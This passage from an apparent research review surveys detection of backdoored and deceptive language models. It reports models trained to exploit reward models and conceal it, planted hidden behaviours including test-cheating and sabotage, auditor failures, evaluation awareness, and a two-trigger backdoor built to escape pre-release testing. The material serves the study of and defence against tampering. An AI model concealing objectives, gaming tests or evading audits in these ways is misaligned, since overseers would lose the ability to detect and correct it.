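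Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that this works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. For another class, which includes functions that depend on only a few parts of the input, they can produce an entire cleaned model. The user only needs to query the model, not see inside it. Their setting also lets the attacker choose which input to corrupt, which makes it more like the stop-sign attack than a setting with a random trigger.

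The method guarantees a result that is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, but individual answers can still be wrong. The guarantee also depends on knowing what kind of pattern the correct answers follow, and nobody has shown that the relation between a photograph's pixels and the type of traffic sign is close to a simple polynomial. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. Even if the method removed a backdoor, it would not tell the user that anyone had tampered with the model.

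### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results show that, in the worst case, tampering can escape every efficient inspection, but they do not show that the tampering people carry out in practice is hard to detect. Tests on deliberately altered classifiers often found backdoors at rates well above chance. This is consistent with the theorems because those attackers had not used cryptography to hide their work.

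Data poisoning may be unable to provide that kind of protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can teach the model a secret rule for recognising triggers only through the labels of the training examples. If the model can learn the rule through ordinary training, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

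This is reassuring about attackers who can only plant text or photographs for others to train on. It applies less to a dishonest supplier, who controls the whole training process and can change the weights directly. It also concerns reconstructing a rule from examples of triggers, which a customer who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have.

A defender may also know more than the theorems assume. ARC points out that the hidden backdoor in a general circuit would be easy to detect with the attacker's secret key, so knowing how someone built a model could help a defender find a backdoor that inspecting the finished model wouldn't reveal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest requiring the supplier to prove that it followed the agreed training procedure. This would suit a customer who is only renting computing power, but it is much harder to arrange when the supplier also decides how to train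 the model.

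## Audits of language models with hidden behaviours

The theorems describe the tampering that would in principle be hardest to detect. In an audit, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a language model, and another group or an AI agent tries to find it. The auditors know that something is hidden and have no other task, so neglect and fatigue should matter less than in the earlier experiments. If explanations still add little, the problem is probably what they show or how auditors interpret them.

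### A model trained to please its graders

Developers often train a language model using a second model, called a reward model, that scores its answers. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. They first added invented documents to its training text about a fictional University of Oxford research paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and one against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

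Planting such documents is a form of data poisoning. The resulting model acts on its hidden objective in many ordinary conversations, without the secret trigger that a typical backdoor needs.

Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams had several techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits their success to inspecting the active features of a sparse autoencoder. This is some of the best evidence that explanations can help people find tampering.

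However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data. It also describes a later experiment in which AI auditors could succeed if the sparse autoencoder was trained on the same data as the tampered model, but failed if its training data left out the invented documents. A sparse autoencoder may therefore work partly as an indirect way of searching the training data.

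### Giving the same task to AI agents

People can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can run it repeatedly and measure how often it succeeds. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the task set by Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs. The agent tended to stick with its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

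Pooling runs helps less than one might expect from the success rate of single runs. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one of ten runs would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But the runs may all miss the same things, and whoever combines the results still has to tell the right finding from the wrong ones.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to the agent's success. The researchers had developed the agent on the same task they used to test it, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

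Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the audit with a different agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A sparse autoencoder trained only on general text, without the invented documents, did not reliably improve the agent's success rate, whether or not the agent could search the training data. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual preferences, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none that connected them as flaws in reward models.

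Access to more training data did not always help either. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the data. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected the problem to be, while those with only the early text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

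### Explanations written as sentences

The same researchers had more success with a new kind of explanation, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models. The first receives h, a list of numbers that describes the tampered model's internal activity at one point in a text, and writes a description of it in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers as ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance between h and ĥ small. The researchers measure success as:

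V = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activity over many texts. V is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is perfect. If the average squared error is 0.3 and the average squared distance from h̄ is 1, V is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached values between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions carried much but not all of the information in the numbers.

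Agents with this tool identified the hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it contained chocolate, and then read descriptions of the model's internal activity that labelled the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The tool also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data.

The conditions were favourable. The researchers read the model's activity at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned specific preferences but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules used in earlier work to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they had found the old rules undervalued. This change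 makes comparison with earlier results harder.

These descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions' general themes are more trustworthy than their details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several points in the text. Like users of feature attributions, an auditor who reads a suspicious sentence in a description therefore has to decide whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

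In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) later developed extensions to the tool that reduce the number of false claims and improve results on auditing tasks. They also found that training an autoencoder for longer can make it worse at some of those tasks, so better reconstruction doesn't necessarily give an auditor better evidence.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

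Studying one tampered model reveals little about others, so Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 for their AuditBench tests. They planted 14 behaviours in the language model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For example, one version always flatters the user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

The researchers planted each behaviour in one of two ways. They trained the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which it had behaved that way. They then trained each version not to reveal the behaviour under questioning, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised revealing answers. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them give 56 models.

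The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, told to find the planted behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it made ten guesses, and a separate language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

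| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations held by Petri, another AI agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. Another technique makes it write what a user might say, and prefilling makes it begin its answer with chosen words. The helper model generated many varied prompts for these techniques, a task the auditor did not do well by itself.

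The auditor also tried five white-box tools. Three provide explanations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The logit lens translates a model's activity partway through the network into predicted words. The other two steer the model by changing its internal activity while it writes an answer.

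| How the researchers planted and hid the behaviour | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker method of hiding | +6.7 points |
| Conversations, weaker method of hiding | Less than 1 point |
| Documents, stronger method of hiding | −3.5 points |
| Conversations, stronger method of hiding | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all 56 models, these changes almost cancel out. But the average includes steering towards honesty, which lowered the success rate and is not an explanation. The other four white-box tools had an implied average success rate of 38% to 39%, about three percentage points higher than with chat alone. Of these, activation oracles and the other kind of steering helped most. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit for any of the four groups.

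The best black-box tool, which combined text completion with a helper model, worked much better on models trained on documents than on models trained on conversations. The auditor using it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents may reproduce something like them when asked to continue a text, so part of the tool's success may come from how the researchers planted the behaviour. On the hardest group, which combined training on conversations with the stronger method of hiding, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

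These success rates are generous because the auditor could make ten guesses and knew that each model had a planted behaviour. All 56 models had one, so the test did not measure a false-alarm rate.

### A feature list that helped and a trigger it missed

Sparse autoencoders were useful in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The auditor identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The list of active features included AI governance and criticism of government systems, so the auditor asked about AI policy until the bias became clear.

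If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time in a single comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case from many, so the numbers alone are weak evidence, but the features' relevance to the planted behaviour makes a real effect more likely. The auditor did even better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either text completion or prefilling supported by a helper model.

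Another model behaved more like one with a backdoor, giving only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and behaving normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when a helper model had the tampered model write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

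The design of the sparse autoencoder tool may explain why it did not reveal this trigger. It showed only the features active on 50 fixed, general prompts, and the auditor could not choose others. If none of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the trigger was absent and the features would not reveal it. The researchers had also used a sparse autoencoder built for the original Llama model, which might have no feature for something a model learned later. An auditor who could choose the prompts might learn more from the tool.

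### Why good evidence did not become findings

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that produced good evidence did not help the auditor. The researchers suggest three reasons.

When the auditor had text completion without a helper model, it never used the tool in two-thirds of runs. It succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the version with a helper model reliably exposed. This result shows that telling an auditor to investigate is not enough to make it try every available tool. It is not evidence that AI auditors neglect explanations, because text completion is a way of prompting a model rather than an explanation. The auditor also used prefilling poorly, often forcing the model to begin with words it would probably have written anyway.

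Noisy evidence could also mislead the auditor. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. Steering towards honesty caused similar trouble, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have. On the easiest group of models, the summaries lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points, and steering lowered it by 11. Similarly, some people who saw heat maps in Im and colleagues' experiment overlooked a simple pattern in a model's answers.

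In other runs, the auditor saw relevant evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. One tampered model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Petri's summaries of another model described how its enthusiasm grew during a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

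The language model that checked the tools' output for evidence had been told what the planted behaviour was. A feature about programming formats looks much more significant to someone who already knows about the cheating. Some of the apparent gap between the tools and the auditor may therefore come from hindsight.

Many of the tools' outputs were too long and noisy for the auditor to use directly, so the researchers had other models filter them first. Filtering makes an explanation easier to read, but it could also remove the one odd feature that reveals tampering. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less of this support.

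### How the method of planting affects what auditors find

All the models in AuditBench received extra training devoted largely to the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tested whether this makes tampering unrealistically easy to find. They planted three harmless behaviours in small language models with about a billion parameters. One model gave false facts about baking cakes, another favoured Italian dishes when discussing food, and the third mentioned submarines in military contexts. A particular topic triggered each behaviour, and on average the models showed it in only 0.14% of answers on other topics.

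The researchers planted each behaviour with seven training methods. Six added it after normal training had finished. The seventh changed part of the data used in a late stage of normal training, which is closer to how data poisoning would reach a supplier who trains on data from elsewhere. The researchers adjusted the training so that models made in different ways showed the behaviour about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might seem to work better on some models only because the behaviour was stronger in them.

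The researchers then applied four white-box techniques, including activation oracles and the logit lens. The results varied greatly with the training method, the behaviour and the model's design. Planting the behaviour during normal training often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. Behaviours that a clean model had learned from a tampered model's answers were generally much harder still to find. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

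In the main tests, the tools could compare each tampered model with the version the researchers had trained it from, which customers seldom have. On the other hand, the models were far smaller than those people use for most work, and the tools may behave differently on large ones. The variation between tampering methods is reason enough to be cautious about the success rates in other audits, because an attacker can choose the method that leaves the fewest traces.

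### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help predict behaviour that arose naturally. An AI agent searched models' answers to real users for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, the language model Gemma gave the wrong range for a function in a computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

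The researchers turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. A second agent estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could read the conversation, and in some conditions it could use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

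None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models. The result was the same with agents from three AI companies. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but this did not help. The agents used the explanations, which sometimes led them to the right answer. In other cases the explanations misled them or omitted the relevant information, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

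The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's explanations explicitly included the cause for only 0.6%. The agent had to guess the cause from hints, such as an idea appearing in the explanation near the words in question.

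Karvonen and colleagues think that tools did better in earlier audits because narrow training leaves internal activity that doesn't fit the conversation. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a word secret. An auditor can find the word by looking for concepts that are active just before the model answers but appear nowhere in the prompt. A natural behaviour produces no such concept, because the prompt already contains its cause.

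Tampering is also deliberate training, so it might leave the same kind of trace. The negative result is therefore less discouraging for detecting tampering than for explanations in general. However, when a trigger is present, an auditor needs the skill that was tested, which is recognising that a particular phrase in the prompt caused the answer. These explanations rarely state that connection. If a backdoor leaves no stray concept on ordinary prompts, they may reveal little with or without the trigger.

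The agents could not edit the prompts, since doing so would have given them the answer. Real auditors usually can edit prompts, and if they have one that contains the trigger, deleting a suspicious phrase and running the model again is a more direct test than reading the model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, describes making tools for reading internal activity clearly useful to AI agents as an open challenge.

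### Whether AI auditors solve the problem of people not looking

AI agents avoid some of the weaknesses of human readers, who may spend only seconds on an explanation. Agents can read thousands of pages, and each run starts from the same state, so they don't become habituated from one audit to the next. However, Anthropic found that its agents had trouble keeping track of long investigations, sometimes in ways a person would not. Agents also still have to report their findings to someone who can act on them.

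In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this last step. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it from an audit. They mixed these with two harmless versions. Petri then generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions and produced scores and a summary for each model. A researcher who normally reviews such audits had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

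The researcher identified all five models correctly. Petri's overall scores and summaries exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Petri had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but combining thousands of results hid this evidence. The harmless versions also misbehaved in minor ways, which made the averages hard to tell apart. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

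This audit used the models' behaviour, not explanations of their internals, but the same thing could happen to an odd feature among thousands. An AI auditor can reduce how much a person has to read, but the person won't see what its summary leaves out unless they look further. The human reviewer was an expert who knew that some models might be saboteurs, and sabotage was far more common in this test than tampering is likely to be in practice.

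A good reference model would have made the task much easier. The ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved so much less than the five test models that, according to Treutlein and colleagues, comparing its automated scores with theirs would have been enough to identify the saboteurs. Developers who audit a series of similar models are more likely than customers to have such a reference.

Relying on AI auditors also gives attackers a new target. Anthropic uses its existing models to help assess new ones, and Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model could undermine these assessments. An attacker who had tampered with the auditor might not need to hide any tampering with the model it examines.

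People may also fail to use an explanation because nobody produces it. In an audit described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors did not use sparse autoencoders because training them for each model would have taken significant time and effort. These auditors were specialists looking for hidden behaviour, so lack of interest does not explain their decision. AI agents reduce the effort of reading explanations, but someone still has to build the tools that produce them.

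### Explanations in audits before release

Anthropic has used explanations of models' internal activity when auditing new models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Natural language autoencoders suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" in one prompt with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so that word alone was not the cause. The explanations led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

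This fault was accidental, but finding it took the same steps as tracing data poisoning would. The investigators noticed strange behaviour, read an explanation, tested it and found the bad examples in the training data. However, they started from an obviously wrong answer, which a backdoor would not produce until its trigger appeared.

The investigators may not have needed the explanation either. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples, including this one, in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Investigators would still need to check a guess, and an explanation might help them decide which guess to check first, but these examples don't show that the investigators would have failed without one.

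Developers also use these tools to look for thoughts that a model does not express, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. This matters for audits because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. In 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders detected signs of such awareness in more than 5% of conversations. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned being tested. The tool also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations.

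Nobody can directly check what a model suspects, so the researchers tested whether the measurements changed as expected. Signs of awareness generally became less common when they made the prompts more realistic. Researchers can therefore use the tool to compare tests, but not to find the probability that a model has recognised a particular test. Karvonen and colleagues note that in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, which report Anthropic's tests of those models, Anthropic also uses interpretability on questions with no known answer. Most of the examples in these cards come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

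None of these cases involved tampering. Banerjee and Aarne think methods for auditing models for tampering are significantly underdeveloped, and describe a backdoor that would be especially hard to find before release. The backdoor would activate only when two triggers appeared together, such as signs that a program is American and the name of a company that never appears in the developer's tests. If each trigger appeared independently in one in 1,000 test prompts, both would appear in about one in a million.
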